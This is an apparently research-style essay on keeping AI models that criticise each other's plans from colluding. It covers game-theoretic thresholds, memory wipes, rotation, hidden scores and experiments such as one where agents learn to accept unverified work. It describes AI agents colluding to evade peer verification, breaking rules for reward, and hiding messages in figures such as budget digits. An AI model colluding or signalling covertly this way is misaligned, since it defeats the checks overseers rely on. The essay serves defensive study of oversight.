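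The company can prevent this by aggregating only where a single breach would not stand out. If the pool contains a varying number of models that are always candid, exposures happen every week, and the other models learn little from one more. The company can also report something other than exposures, such as "Migration plans last quarter allowed too little time for testing". That helps every proposer plan better without revealing whether a partner was candid.

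Full hiding is the simplest policy to enforce and gives proposers the least information to piece together, but it also prevents a model from learning from its rivals. Nobody seems to have measured how much each kind of feedback improves honest proposals, so the company would have to compare them on its own jobs. I would start by hiding all shared history and giving each proposer private corrections without names or scores. If the proposers kept repeating mistakes that others had fixed, I would add the common guide, updated at long and irregular intervals.

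A fixed program or a person outside the pool should decide what goes into that feedback. In *Collusion with Optimal Information Disclosure*, Sugaya and Wolitzky (2026) analyse an intermediary that observes demand or costs and tells competing firms only what maximises their joint profit. Its best policy is to withhold the exact level of demand or costs once it passes a certain threshold. If the company let another model with a stake in the proposers' rewards summarise past jobs for them, that model could choose what to leave out in the same way.

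## Limiting memory and shortening the horizon

Even if the company never shows A and B another past result, each may carry its own notes from one job to the next. If A writes "B reported my spare server" in a file on Monday, it can use that note to retaliate on Tuesday without seeing a leaderboard.

The company can wipe each proposer's memory at the end of an episode, a bounded piece of work made up of one or more jobs. It can instead give the proposer a memory window, which keeps only the most recent jobs. Or it can end the working relationship early.

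| Measure | What it removes | What it leaves |
|---|---|---|
| Wiping memory between episodes | Punishment for anything done in an earlier episode | Punishment within an episode |
| Keeping a short memory window | Punishment that depends on older jobs | Punishment for recent jobs |
| Ending the interaction early | Later jobs on which to punish | Full memory until the end |

### Collusion with one job of memory

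A proposer needs to remember only the previous job to play the grim trigger, even though the punishment lasts for ever. Suppose A and B each pad on the first job, and after that only if both padded on the previous one. Once A exposes B, both are candid on the next job, and because they were candid on that job, they are candid on the one after, and so on. The punishment therefore continues after both have forgotten the breach. A loses 2 points on every later job, as it would if B remembered everything, so the threshold is still a discount factor of 1/3.

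Under this rule, one mistake ends the collusion. A more forgiving rule is to pad after any job on which both proposers did the same thing, and to be candid after any job on which they differed. If A exposes B, both are candid on the next job. On that job they did the same thing, so both pad again afterwards. A earns 4 and then 1 instead of 3 and then 3, and collusion holds if

3 + 3d ≥ 4 + d

which means that d must be at least 1/2. Neither proposer gains by skipping the punishment. If it padded while its partner was candid, it would earn 0 instead of 1 and bring on another candid job.

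With a longer window, the punishment can last longer. If the proposers are candid whenever they differed on one of the last k jobs, a breach costs A 2 points on each of the next k jobs, and collusion holds if

2(d + d² + … + dᵏ) ≥ 1

| Jobs remembered | Threshold under the forgiving rule |
|---|---|
| None | No discount factor is enough |
| 1 | 0.50 |
| 2 | 0.37 |
| 3 | 0.34 |
| All | 0.33 |

Cutting a memory of a hundred jobs to three therefore achieves almost nothing. Even the threshold of 0.50 is low, because a proposer that gives every job equal weight meets it if it expects one more job on average.

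Forgiveness matters because models make mistakes. If each proposer does the opposite of what its rule prescribes on one job in a hundred, then under the unforgiving rule a mistake ends the padding after about fifty jobs on average, and the pair is very unlikely to restart it. Under the forgiving rule, the pair usually resumes padding after one candid job, and both proposers pad on about 96 per cent of jobs.

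A proposer can follow the forgiving rule from its last score alone, without seeing its rival's plan or even remembering its own. A score of 3 or 1 means the two did the same thing, and a score of 4 or 0 means they differed. This gives the company another reason to leave scores out of the prompt.

### What economists have proved about short memories

A strategy has bounded recall of length L if the play it prescribes depends only on the last L rounds. *Folk Theorems with Bounded Recall under (Almost) Perfect Monitoring* (Mailath and Olszewski, 2008) proves that the folk theorem still holds when players may use only such strategies, provided that every player sees the others' actions. L must be long enough for the outcome in question, but it can stay fixed as players become more patient.

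Short memories make some arrangements harder to enforce. Suppose A exposes B on odd jobs and B exposes A on even ones, so that each earns 2 points on average. Mailath and Olszewski show that this kind of deal can fail when players remember only three rounds. During a punishment, a player can act as if the cycle had already restarted. Soon the three rounds they remember look like part of the cycle, and the players stop the punishment early. Because each player can foresee this, the threat of punishment no longer deters them.

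Their solution is to set aside certain rounds for announcements. On every tenth job, say, both proposers would signal through their actions whether the arrangement still stands, and each would use what it saw to decide how to act on the next nine jobs. They would need to know the job number to do this, so the company has another reason to withhold it.

Proposers may not need job numbers, because a plan can hold a great deal of information. Barlo, Carmona and Sabourian (2009), in *Repeated games with one-memory*, proved that one round of memory is enough for a folk theorem if players are patient and have a rich enough choice of actions. Mailath and Olszewski explain that players can encode the whole history in a single action. A budget of 41,307 dollars, for example, could carry a message in its last digits. The company can make this harder by rounding the figures it passes on, as well as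 rewriting the prose.

For two-player games, the theorem also requires that the players have a common punishment. In the running example, mutual candour is such a punishment, since it holds both proposers to 1 point at once. Barlo and colleagues also give examples of games in which one round of memory supports fewer outcomes than a full history. Barlo, Carmona and Sabourian (2016), in *Bounded memory Folk Theorem*, extended the result to games with any number of players. A finite memory was enough, and the players needed no messages, shared random numbers or strategies that depend on the date.

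Short memory may do more to prevent collusion when players see one another's actions imperfectly. Mailath and Olszewski cite a 2005 result by Cole and Kocherlakota on the prisoner's dilemma with noisy public signals. For some payoffs and noise levels, players who always act alike can gain from cooperation if their recall is unlimited, but not if it is bounded.

Earlier work by Mailath and Morris, which the same paper discusses, suggests that limiting memory could instead help collusion survive. If each player's record differs slightly from the others', arrangements with bounded recall can survive, but those that rely on unlimited recall typically break down. The company therefore can't tell from theory alone whether a short window will add to the protection it gets from blurring outcomes.

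### A short window in a rotating pool

Rotation makes a short window more useful, because B may forget what A did before the two meet again. Suppose that the models in a pool of N recognise one another, that only the exposed model retaliates, and that each remembers its own last L jobs. A is B's partner on one in every N − 1 of B's jobs, so the chance that they meet before B forgets is

p = 1 − ((N − 2)/(N − 1))ᴸ

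If they do meet, both are candid, which gives B a new reason to punish A and restarts the window. A can therefore expect p + p² + p³ + … = p/(1 − p) punished jobs, and it loses 2 points on each. A gains 1 point by exposing B, so if p is below one third, A does better by exposing B, however patient it is.

| Models in the pool | Longest window that deters collusion at any level of patience |
|---|---|
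| 6 | 1 job |
| 10 | 3 jobs |
| 21 | 7 jobs |

Rotation alone cannot prevent collusion, because sufficiently patient proposers can collude in any finite pool. However, the result for limited memory covers only personal retaliation. In a contagion strategy, a model that was candid on its last job is candid on the next, so remembering one job is enough to keep the punishment spreading. The company also loses the benefit of limiting memory if a model can save a note such as "A exposed me" outside the memory window.

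### Wiping memory completely

A proposer is playing a one-round game only if it carries nothing over from earlier rounds. Mailath and Olszewski point out that players with no recall can still follow a timetable, such as doing one thing on even dates and another on odd ones. But they can't punish anyone for departing from it, so a collusive timetable wouldn't hold in the running example, where each proposer earns more on every job by being candid.

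If A and B always work together, the company may need to wipe only one's memory. If A forgets everything, nothing B does can affect A's later conduct, so B has no reason to stay silent even if it remembers everything. If A understands this, it expects B to be candid and does best to be candid too. The pricing experiments by Keppo and colleagues partly fit this reasoning, since hiding the rival's past prices from one seller reduced the markup but didn't eliminate it. Leaving B's memory intact would also preserve some of the working knowledge that a full wipe destroys.

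Occasional memory wipes are much weaker because proposers can punish a breach only until the next wipe. The arithmetic is therefore the same as for splitting up a pair. Against very patient proposers, the company would have to wipe both memories after at least two jobs in three, though it wouldn't need a large pool of proposers.

A wipe also erases the effects of a breach. If A exposes B on Tuesday, both may be candid for the rest of the week. After a wipe on Sunday, they have no record that the collusion failed, and if they pad by default, they will pad again on Monday. Theory does not settle whether a wipe ends collusion that has already formed, because that depends on what the models do without their notes.

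### A known last job

If the company wipes memory after every fifth job, a proposer that remembers four jobs can work out that it is on the last one. The usual reasoning backward from a known last job then implies that both proposers should be candid on all five, though there are two exceptions to this.

The first exception arises when a job can end in more than one stable way. Suppose a proposer earns 2 extra points if both plans use a common file format, and loses 1 if only its own plan does. On the last job, both proposers are candid. They can both use the common format and earn 3 points each, or both use their own formats and earn 1 each. In either case, neither gains by switching alone.

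The proposers can therefore agree that they will use the common format on the last job only if nobody has exposed anyone earlier. If A exposes B on the fourth job, it gains 1 point there but loses 2 on the fifth. If d is at least 1/2, the company gets four padded jobs and one honest one. To prevent this, the company should look for favours that the proposers could grant or withhold on the final job, and should itself decide matters such as the file format.

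The second exception arises when proposers doubt one another's reasoning. Suppose that A and B each believe there is a probability x that the other pads out of habit until someone exposes it, even on the last job. If A exposes B on the fourth job, it earns 4 points and then 1. If it waits until the fifth and last job, it earns 3 points and then either 4, if B is a habitual colluder, or 1. Without discounting, A expects 4 + 3x points from waiting and 5 from exposing B on the fourth job. If x is above one third, both proposers prefer to pad on every job but the last.

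Some language models play this way. Affonso (2026), in *Large language models converge on competitive rationality but diverge on cooperation*, tested 25 models from seven developers on ten-round games such as the prisoner's dilemma. The prompt included the full history and the number of rounds. Cooperation again corresponds to collusion.

| Model | Cooperation in round 1 | Cooperation in round 10 |
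|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 and 4.6 | 99–100% | 56–57% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 86.9% | 0.0% |
| GPT-5 Nano | Below 2.7% | Below 2.7% |

Gemini 3 Pro still cooperated more than 54 per cent of the time in round 9. It evidently took the last round into account but did not apply the same reasoning to earlier ones. Affonso compares this to a strategy described by Kreps and colleagues, in which a player builds a reputation for cooperating and exploits it at the end. The Claude Opus results suggest that the doubt in the second exception can be well founded, since those models cooperated in more than half of final rounds, compared with about 10 to 20 per cent for people.

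These rates pool games against other models with games against fixed strategies, such as always defecting, so they don't show how two copies of Gemini 3 Pro would treat each other. The experiment also doesn't show whether a model cooperates because it values cooperation for its own sake or because it doesn't reason backwards. Either way, announcing a ten-job limit would probably get the company only one reliably honest check from a proposer that behaved like Gemini 3 Pro.

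Smaller models may ignore the end of a game. In a working draft, *LLM Agents as Static Level-k Players in Behavioural Games*, Teo (2026) tested Qwen 2.5 models with 0.5 to 32 billion parameters. Groups of four played ten rounds of a public goods game. People's contributions usually decline in this game, but the models' stayed flat or rose at every size. The models did not contribute less in the final round, even when the prompt identified it.

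### An uncertain end

Proposers who don't know which job is the last can't reason backwards from it. In the running example, a one in three chance of another job is enough to sustain collusion, so ending projects at random helps only if most of them end after a single job.

Keeping a fixed end secret can be a worse defence against collusion than announcing it. In *Auditing Game-Theoretic Measures of Strategic Reasoning in LLMs* (Pechon-Elkins and Chun, 2026), seven models played a prisoner's dilemma that always ended after 15 rounds. The prompt showed the current round but not the total. Cooperation was 94.5 per cent in the first two rounds and still 89.5 per cent in rounds 11 to 15. The models could also exchange promises, which may have helped them cooperate.

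The first release of that study reported a clear decline in cooperation. Some of the models used up their word limit on hidden reasoning and returned blank answers, which the software recorded as defections. This affected 78 per cent of Kimi K2's moves. The decline mostly disappeared when Pechon-Elkins and Chun corrected the figures. The company could make the same mistake if its software recorded a missing comment as candour, so it should count blank answers separately.

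In *Strategic Intelligence in Large Language Models*, Payne and Alloui-Cros (2025) told models the chance that a prisoner's dilemma match would end after each round, which was 10, 25 or 75 per cent depending on the tournament. With their payoffs, the grim trigger can sustain cooperation only if the chance of another round is at least 50 per cent. It could therefore do so when the chance of ending was 10 or 25 per cent, but not when it was 75 per cent and matches lasted 1.3 rounds on average.

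In that third case, Gemini 2.5 Flash began defecting while GPT-4o-mini kept cooperating. The researchers ran each tournament only once, and both models are now old. A short horizon can discourage collusion only in models that take it into account, and in Teo's experiment, only the instruction-tuned 32-billion-parameter model cooperated more when the end was open than when it was fixed.

The company also cannot assume that a result will hold for the next version of a model. Affonso found that cooperation fell from 50.3 per cent in GPT-4o Mini to 1.5 per cent in GPT-5 Nano, and rose from 8.3 per cent in Gemini 2.0 Flash to 56.8 per cent in Gemini 3 Flash.

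### The memory curse

The most detailed evidence on memory windows comes from Liu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *The Memory Curse*. They tested seven open models with 7 to 120 billion parameters and varied the number of past rounds each model could see from 0 to 80. Two or three copies of the same model played up to 500 rounds, and the researchers ran each combination of model, game and window three times.

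The four games were a prisoner's dilemma, a public goods game, a trust game and a traveller's dilemma. In the traveller's dilemma, two players each claim an amount, and the one that claims less earns a bonus at the other's expense. According to the prompt, the models would play the same partners throughout, each round had a 99 per cent chance of being followed by another, and their goal was to maximise their total long-run payoff.

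| Game and model | No memory | 1 round | 2 rounds | 10 rounds | 80 rounds |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prisoner's dilemma, GPT-OSS-20B | 47.4% | 99.1% | 92.1% | 23.4% | 20.6% |
| Prisoner's dilemma, Llama-3.3-70B | 36.0% | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Public goods, GPT-OSS-120B | 0.0% | 72.5% | 75.4% | 23.1% | 4.0% |
| Public goods, Llama-4-Scout | 3.8% | 90.0% | 82.6% | 63.1% | 45.8% |
| Traveller's dilemma, Qwen2.5-Coder-32B | 25.9% | 98.3% | 88.9% | 34.7% | 8.0% |
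| Trust game, Gemma-3-12B | 1.4% | 0.1% | 51.2% | 31.8% | 9.5% |

Cooperation was often low without memory, peaked when the models could see only a few past rounds, and fell as they could see more. Liu and colleagues found this decline, which they called the memory curse, in 18 of the 28 combinations of model and game. Some declines were small, such as Mistral-7B's fall from 37.8 to 34.8 per cent in the trust game.

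A principal that shortens its proposers' memory without removing it entirely may increase collusion. If its proposers behaved like GPT-OSS-20B, cutting their memory from 80 rounds to two would raise collusion from 20.6 to 92.1 per cent. In the prisoner's dilemma, which has the same structure as the running example, all seven models cooperated in at least 99 per cent of choices when they could see just one round.

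Liu and colleagues argue that an accidental defection provokes retaliation, and that a long window keeps the record of both in view, which stops the models from trusting each other again. In a short window the record soon disappears, much as it does under the forgiving rule. To check that the content of the memory was responsible rather than its length, they replaced 78 of the visible rounds in the 80-round trust game with invented records of mutual cooperation. Cooperation recovered substantially in all five models they tested.

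A principal would be taking a risk if it left the proposers' memories long and relied on them to stop cooperating. In the ten combinations without a marked decline, five of them in the prisoner's dilemma, cooperation stayed above 90 per cent at every memory window of two rounds or more. The pairs in *Sticky Collusion* also kept their full history and went on colluding.

Unequal memories may disrupt cooperation more than short ones. When Liu and colleagues paired a model that saw two rounds with a copy that saw 80, the pair cooperated less than two copies that each saw two rounds, mainly because the copy with the long memory cooperated less. With Llama-4-Scout in the trust game, that copy cooperated 28 percentage points less often than its partner. A company that has to leave its proposers some memory could try giving them memories of very different lengths, although nobody seems to have tested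 this on proposers that criticise one another's plans.

Removing all memory did not reliably stop cooperation either. In the prisoner's dilemma, models with no memory had no record of whether anyone had cooperated with them, but they still cooperated in 2.7 to 81.7 per cent of choices. When they answered without first writing out their reasoning, the range was 87 to 100 per cent.

The prompt may be part of the reason. Models with no memory still read in it that their partner would see their choice in later rounds and might respond to it. A model that takes this into account has a reason to cooperate even if it can't remember anything itself. The company should therefore remove any mention of future jobs from the prompt when it wipes a proposer's memory.

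The proposers should probably also be allowed to reason before they answer. With an 80-round window in the trust game, Llama-3.3-70B cooperated 6.9 per cent of the time with written reasoning and 100 per cent without it. The effect varied across games and models, but written reasoning generally made cooperation more likely to break down as the window grew.

These results come from fairly small models playing copies of themselves in abstract games, and some varied widely between runs. With a 40-round memory window in the traveller's dilemma, GPT-OSS-120B cooperated 34.2 per cent of the time on average, with a standard deviation of 46.6 points across runs. The percentages are therefore a poor guide to what would happen in a company using larger models from several developers, but they are reason enough to test a short window before relying on it.

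### Memory outside the context

Clearing a proposer's context, the text it receives for a job, leaves other records in place. B can still learn what A did last week from a code comment, a shared task list or a file on a test server. The supposedly isolated agents that exchanged messages in July 2026 used a shared place of this kind. At each reset, the company should restore every file that the proposers can write to from a clean copy, then check what a fresh proposer can still read.

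Some traces are part of the work itself. If the company paid for the spare test server in A's last plan, that server may still be running, and B can see that nobody objected to it. The company can't erase its own infrastructure to make B forget, but it can write its own description of the current system for both proposers and leave out who asked for each part and when.

Training is a more durable kind of memory because it changes the model's weights, and wiping the context does not reverse that. Liu and colleagues, for example, trained a small set of added weights for Mistral-7B on written reasoning from the public goods game, choosing examples that focused on long-term benefits. They did not select for cooperation, but 98 per cent of the examples ended in a cooperative choice.

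| Game, with an 80-round window | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Public goods | 50.3% | 99.9% |
| Prisoner's dilemma | 85.3% | 100% |
| Trust game | 34.8% | 100% |
| Traveller's dilemma | 16.6% | 95.9% |

The model cooperated more in all four games, although its training examples came from only one. Liu and colleagues increased cooperation on purpose, but a company could do something similar by accident. If it fine-tunes its proposers on the jobs with the highest joint scores, it will mostly select jobs on which both proposers padded, because the pair earns 6 points when both pad and 2 when both are candid.

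If the company's training updates credit a proposer with points from later jobs, the proposer can learn that staying silent about its partner now leads the partner to stay silent later. If each update counts only points from the current job, training favours exposing a silent partner, which earns 4 points, over staying silent, which earns 3.

That protection disappears if the company also chooses between versions by their total scores. Suppose it runs several fixed pairs for thirty jobs and keeps the pair with the most points. Two versions that always pad earn 90 points each, while two that are always candid earn 30. The company would keep the colluders even though each training update was based on a single job.

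Swapping partners during the trial corrects this. If half the versions always pad, half are always candid, and the company pairs them at random, a padding version averages about 1.5 points per job and a candid one about 2.5. But versions that recognise one another could still pad selectively, so the company should hide their identities during training as well as in use.

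## Testing the design on language models

No published experiment seems to have tested the whole design of rotation, hidden names, hidden results and wiped memory on AI proposers. The closest is *Sticky Collusion*, in which Joshua Cahyono, of the Nanyang AI Safety group in Singapore, let pairs of language models start colluding and then removed their reward, one partner or some of their memory. The results are relevant to rotation and short memory, and the company can use the same method to test the other measures.

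The agents played the peer-verification game, in which an agent may accept its peer's work only after receiving the complete log, which never arrives. In this version, each agent checked whether a Python function met its specification. It could then send its peer two messages of 200 characters, but the logs were 2,000 to 24,000 characters long.

### Saving a history and changing one thing

Each pair played for points until both agents had accepted without the log in two episodes. Cahyono treated collusion as formed at that point, saved the pair's history and resumed several copies of it with one thing changed in each, usually for three to five more episodes. Because the copies share the same past, a difference between them cannot come from how the collusion began.

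GPT-6-Luna, DeepSeek V4.1 Flash and Gemini-3.1-Flash-Lite each supplied 15 histories. These 45 histories, together with some pairs that started fresh, gave 1,325 runs.

The experiment had three controls. In one, the reward continued and nothing else changed. In another, 45 fresh pairs played ten episodes each without any reward, and none colluded. Fresh agents therefore followed the rule and rejected by default, so any agent that still accepted after a change had carried that behaviour over from before it.

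The third control checked whether agents just repeat what they did before. *Old Habits Die Hard* (2026) found that a behaviour earlier in a conversation sometimes makes its repetition more likely. Cahyono cut off each history before the first episode in which both agents accepted, which left mostly rejections, and changed the rule to allow a verdict based on a summary. In 88 of 90 cases, the agent accepted in its first verdict under the new rule. This shows that the agents were responding to the rule rather than repeating earlier verdicts, at least when they had a record of obeying it.

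### When the reward stops

Removing scores from the prompts mostly did not stop proposers that had learned to collude. The table gives the share of later episodes in which both agents accepted without the log.

| Change to the saved history | GPT-6-Luna | DeepSeek | Gemini |
|---|---|---|---|
| None, reward continues | 83% | 100% | 100% |
| Reward stops, agents not told | 78% | 100% | 100% |
| Reward stops, agents told | 56% | 100% | 97% |
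| Each acceptance without the log costs 10 points | 66% | 100% | 98% |
| Same penalty, with a message naming the breach | 19% | 82% | 86% |
| Reward stops, both memories wiped | 0% | 0% | 0% |

The fall to 56 per cent in GPT-6-Luna was inconsistent, since collusion decreased after the notice in only eight of its 15 histories. Deleting the system prompt's instruction to maximise reward made no further difference. Only the message naming the breach clearly changed GPT-6-Luna's behaviour, and it had much less effect on the other two models.

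Nine of the histories, five from Gemini and four from DeepSeek, had begun with an explicit agreement to accept. All nine pairs kept colluding in every episode, whether or not they were told that the points had stopped, even though an agent that made a deal for points might be expected to drop it without them.

Hiding scores therefore does little for proposers that already have the habit, so the company should hide them from the first job.

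### Replacing one agent or both

To replace an agent, Cahyono wiped its memory, so that a fresh agent took over under the same name while its partner remembered everything.

| | GPT-6-Luna | DeepSeek | Gemini |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Reward stopped:** verdicts in which the remaining colluder accepted | 73% | 99% | 56% |
| **Reward stopped:** verdicts in which the newcomer accepted | 0% | 0% | 0% |
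| **Reward continuing:** collusion re-formed within five episodes, one agent replaced | 15 of 30 runs | 15 of 15 | 13 of 15 |
| **Reward continuing:** collusion re-formed within five episodes, both replaced | 2 of 15 runs | 15 of 15 | 4 of 15 |

With the reward stopped, no pair colluded after the replacement, because the newcomer always rejected. But the remaining colluder kept accepting unverified work. Even with a notice that their partner was new and remembered nothing, GPT-6-Luna's colluders still accepted in 73 per cent of verdicts, and they never mentioned the replacement in their reasons.

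The newcomer had some influence. For each of GPT-6-Luna and Gemini, colluders accepted less often beside a newcomer than beside their old partner in 12 of 15 histories. They were probably not retaliating, because the agents no longer received reviews of each other's verdicts and had little chance to notice that the newcomer was rejecting their work.

The runs with continuing reward are a better test of retaliation, because there the colluder did learn that the newcomer had rejected its work. Under a grim trigger, it would have rejected the newcomer's work from then on, but the colluders accepted in 75, 99 and 81 per cent of their verdicts. Gemini's 81 per cent is below the rate of at least 97 per cent in pairs where nobody was replaced, so it may have reacted mildly. But most of this behaviour looks like the learned habit described earlier.

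Collusion came back faster with one colluder in place mainly because one of the two agents was already accepting. The colluders did little to make GPT-6-Luna newcomers accept. These newcomers accepted in 40 per cent of verdicts, against 31 per cent for agents in pairs where both were fresh, and the difference was not consistent across histories. The colluders accepted in 75 per cent, so if the two agents' decisions were independent, both would accept in 30 per cent of episodes, close to the observed 33 per cent. Gemini was the only model whose newcomers clearly accepted more often beside a colluder, at 49 per cent against 22 per cent.

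Collusion also re-formed when the newcomer came from another developer. With the reward continuing, this happened in 69 of 90 runs, while collusion arose in 38 of 90 runs when both agents were fresh.

| Remaining colluder | Newcomer | Re-formed with the colluder kept | Re-formed with both fresh |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6-Luna | DeepSeek | 12 of 15 | 5 of 15 |
| GPT-6-Luna | Gemini | 6 of 15 | 1 of 15 |
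| DeepSeek | Gemini | 15 of 15 | 12 of 15 |
| DeepSeek | GPT-6-Luna | 14 of 15 | 9 of 15 |
| Gemini | DeepSeek | 15 of 15 | 9 of 15 |
| Gemini | GPT-6-Luna | 7 of 15 | 2 of 15 |

The difference in speed has the same direction in all six pairings, but it is statistically clear in only two, DeepSeek with a Gemini newcomer and Gemini with a DeepSeek newcomer. The choice of newcomer mattered a good deal. Collusion returned least often when GPT-6-Luna was paired with Gemini, and DeepSeek learned to accept quickly with every partner. A company choosing models for its pool could measure how soon fresh copies of each model start to break a rule for points, and leave out the quickest.

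This is discouraging for rotation, because models can take the habit to their next partners unless the company also wipes their memory when they rotate.

### Partial and full resets

After the reward stopped, wiping both agents' memory ended collusion in every history. Cahyono also tried deleting only one part of the memory, again from both agents and without telling them about the reward.

| Part removed | GPT-6-Luna | DeepSeek | Gemini |
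|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 78% | 100% | 100% |
| Private reflections | 66% | 100% | 90% |
| Reasons given with verdicts | 26% | 99% | 100% |
| Past chat | 0% | 100% | 45% |
| Everything | 0% | 0% | 0% |

Collusion continued in eight of the nine cases in which part of the memory was kept. In GPT-6-Luna it depended on the chat, while in DeepSeek deleting any single part had no effect. In Gemini, the effect of deleting the chat depended on how the collusion had begun. Agents whose histories started with an explicit agreement still colluded in 96 per cent of episodes without the chat, compared with 22 per cent for the others, perhaps because the first group had restated the agreement elsewhere. The company could not have used the results from one model to tell which part to delete for another.

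The partial results need some caution even where deleting the chat worked. GPT-6-Luna may have stopped colluding partly because its history made less sense without the chat. *Causal Attribution for Agentic Decisions* (2026) avoids removing steps from an agent's history because the gap puts the agent in an unfamiliar situation. Replacing the chat with neutral messages of the same length would be a cleaner test.

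A full wipe is harder in a real deployment than in this game, where the memory was a single transcript. Many agents use software that turns past conversations into notes, and later turns those notes into further notes. *Forget the Lineage* (2026) reports a trial in which a model wrote 967 such memories from 2,795 turns of conversation. It also found that mem0, a popular memory system, kept the text of deleted memories in a history table.

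In *AfterDeleteBench*, Saleh, Nahavandi and colleagues (2026) gave an agent a secret, let the system summarise its records, and deleted the original record. With a single question, they then recovered the secret from Qwen2.5-7B in about two thirds of cases, and never from matched agents that had not been given it. They recovered nothing when they also removed or rebuilt every summary that drew on the deleted record.

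The company can run the same check by mentioning a made-up project name in one job, resetting the proposers, and then asking them for the name. If a reset proposer gives the name and a fresh one does not, some information from the job has survived the reset.

The company has to clear a proposer's memory from outside, because telling the proposer to forget usually doesn't work. *Can Agents Forget When Asked?* (2026) found that such a request changed nothing in most memory systems, and that a simple retrieval system stored the request alongside everything else.

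A new model should also not receive old notes. In *Inherited Goal Drift*, Menon, Saebo and colleagues (2026) had GPT-4o-mini run a simulated investment fund until it drifted from its goal of maximising profit, then had other models take over with its history in their context. Qwen3-235B and Gemini 2.5 Flash kept to the goal when they ran the fund from the start, but mostly continued the drift when they took over from GPT-4o-mini. GPT-5.1 returned to the goal. The experiment involved no collusion, but it suggests that replacing a model while keeping its notes may do little to change behaviour.

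Agents collude again even after a perfect wipe if the feedback stays the same. When Cahyono wiped both agents and let the reward continue, the collusion rate over the next five episodes was 12 per cent with GPT-6-Luna, 16 per cent with Gemini and 79 per cent with DeepSeek. Resetting DeepSeek every five episodes would therefore leave most of its collusion in place.

### Why a short window worked here

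In a pilot with five GPT-6-Luna histories, each agent could remember only its most recent episodes once the reward had silently stopped.

| Memory after the stop | Collusive episodes, 1 to 5 | Collusive episodes, 6 to 10 |
|---|---|---|
| Full history | 18 of 25 | 18 of 25 |
| Last five episodes | 6 of 25 | 0 of 25 |
| Last two episodes | 0 of 25 | Not run |

With a window of five, collusion faded as the rewarded episodes dropped out of memory. From the fifth episode on, no agent accepted. The pairs had colluded in some unrewarded episodes by then, but remembering those was not enough to keep them colluding.

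This looks like the opposite of the memory curse, in which Liu and colleagues found that short windows often raised cooperation. In their games, a short memory left out past defections, whereas in the verification game it left out the feedback from which the agents had learned to ignore the rule. The instruction to reject was still in the prompt.

The payoffs also differ. Liu and colleagues' models played for points throughout, so a model that remembered even one round of mutual cooperation could have a reason to continue it, whereas in the pilot the points had stopped. Nobody seems to have tested a short window in the verification game while the reward continues. It would probably work less well, because each new episode would bring more of the feedback that starts the habit.

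A proposer's situation is closer to the pilot's if it is clearly told to report every flaw and sees no scores. If it sees its scores and gains from mutual silence, its situation is closer to Liu and colleagues' games, and a short window could worsen collusion. The company should test the exact window it plans to use, with the feedback it plans to give.

### Why repairing the rule worked at once

The most successful change made the rule possible to follow. Cahyono told the colluding agents that complete logs could now be sent, and planted faults in the work of one agent, Bob. The other agent, Alice, never accepted the faulty work in 45 cases with GPT-6-Luna or 45 with DeepSeek, and accepted it in two of 45 with Gemini. Agents with wiped memories never accepted it.

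Before the repair, an agent lost points by obeying the rule, so it treated a summary as good enough. Once the log could arrive, the agent could obey the rule and still give a correct verdict, so it no longer had a reason to take the shortcut. Alice also saw the fault in the log, which a summary might not have shown.

The result is limited because the test lasted three episodes and counted only faulty work. The experiment's settings list the delivery of the log as scripted, so the test does not show that colluding agents would have sent complete logs themselves. The agents' memories were intact, so the habit could return if the channel failed again.

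A further pilot with GPT-6-Luna suggests that the agents had formed a shared shortcut more than a loyalty to each other. An auditor asked each agent whether the complete log had arrived, and an honest "no" reduced its partner's score by 10 points. The colluding agents did not lie in any of their 60 answers, although they had just accepted answers without the log in 50 of 60 verdicts. When Bob admitted that his answer might be wrong and asked for a favour, Alice accepted his wrong answer in only two of 27 cases.

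The company should check whether its own rules can be followed before it blames its proposers. For example, it might tell B to approve a plan only after checking A's full cost sheet, even though its software cuts off long attachments. Fixing this kind of problem takes little work, but it would not stop the padding in the running example, where both models earn more by staying silent however easy the rule is to follow.

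### Where the results may not carry over

All the main results come from one game with one kind of task, coding, and two rounds of messages. A pilot with five GPT-6-Luna histories used database searches. As in the coding tasks, collusion persisted when the reward stopped without notice, in 12 of 25 episodes, and ended when the agents lost their memory. When the agents were told that the reward had stopped, they colluded in only 1 of 25 episodes, compared with 56 per cent on the coding tasks, so the effect of an announcement may depend on the task.

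Cahyono also used only pairs that had colluded within ten rewarded episodes, and pairs that take longer to start colluding may stop more readily. In many conditions, the collusion rates of DeepSeek and Gemini were so close to 100 per cent that a change could have weakened their collusion without any visible effect. The sample was also small, at 15 histories per model. If a full wipe failed in 18 per cent of DeepSeek's histories, 15 histories would still have a one in twenty chance of showing no failures.

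Cahyono tried the method on two types of market, and neither produced a usable result. In a pricing game with two sellers, the sellers colluded in three of five markets. When a new seller replaced one of them in one of those markets, its first price was above even the monopoly price, so the replacement ended the collusion but did not restore competition. In an auction with five buyers and five sellers, every version of the market stayed at its last price for ten rounds. Even sellers with wiped memories kept to that price, because they read the public record of trades and matched it.

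In both markets, fresh agents had no competitive habit to return to, so their behaviour could not show whether the collusion had ended. The auction also suggests that resets may fail if a fresh proposer can still see last month's padded budget, because it may copy the figure without remembering any deal.

### A test plan for the company

The company should start with fresh proposers. It can plant flaws, such as an unused server or a doubled estimate, in trial plans and keep the flaws that these proposers report at least nine times in ten. Without this step, the company can't tell whether proposers that later stay silent are colluding or just didn't notice the flaw. If fresh proposers rarely report any padding, the company needs to find different models or train them better before it tries rotation.

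To give collusion the best chance of forming, the company should then keep proposers in fixed pairs, with their names, memories and usual feedback, until both members of a pair have ignored planted padding on two jobs. It should save everything the proposers can read. Collusion may take time to form. The selected pairs in *Sticky Collusion* took about six episodes on average with GPT-6-Luna, three with DeepSeek and nearly seven with Gemini. If no pair colludes, the company can give its proposers a history from models that did, although Menon and colleagues' results suggest that some models will ignore it.

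From each saved history, the company runs the following arms on copies of its systems, so that no test plan touches a real server.

| Arm | What changes | What it shows |
|---|---|---|
| Continue | Nothing | How much collusion to expect, and how much identical copies differ |
| One replaced | A fresh model takes A's place and B keeps its memory | Whether B brings the habit to a new partner |
| Old notes, new models | Two new models receive the old notes | Whether the notes alone carry the habit |
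| Short window | Both keep only the planned number of jobs | Whether the window reduces collusion or increases it |
| Full reset | Both lose all memory and all files they wrote | Whether anything survives the reset, and how soon collusion returns |
| Full design | Rotation, hidden names, hidden results and resets together | Whether the system is ready to use |

The test also needs an arm of fresh proposers that have never colluded and see no scores. They should work on the same jobs as the other arms, and their criticism serves as the standard for honest criticism. Each arm should run for at least ten jobs, because collusion that returns slowly would not show up in five. All arms except the fresh one should use the feedback the company will give in practice.

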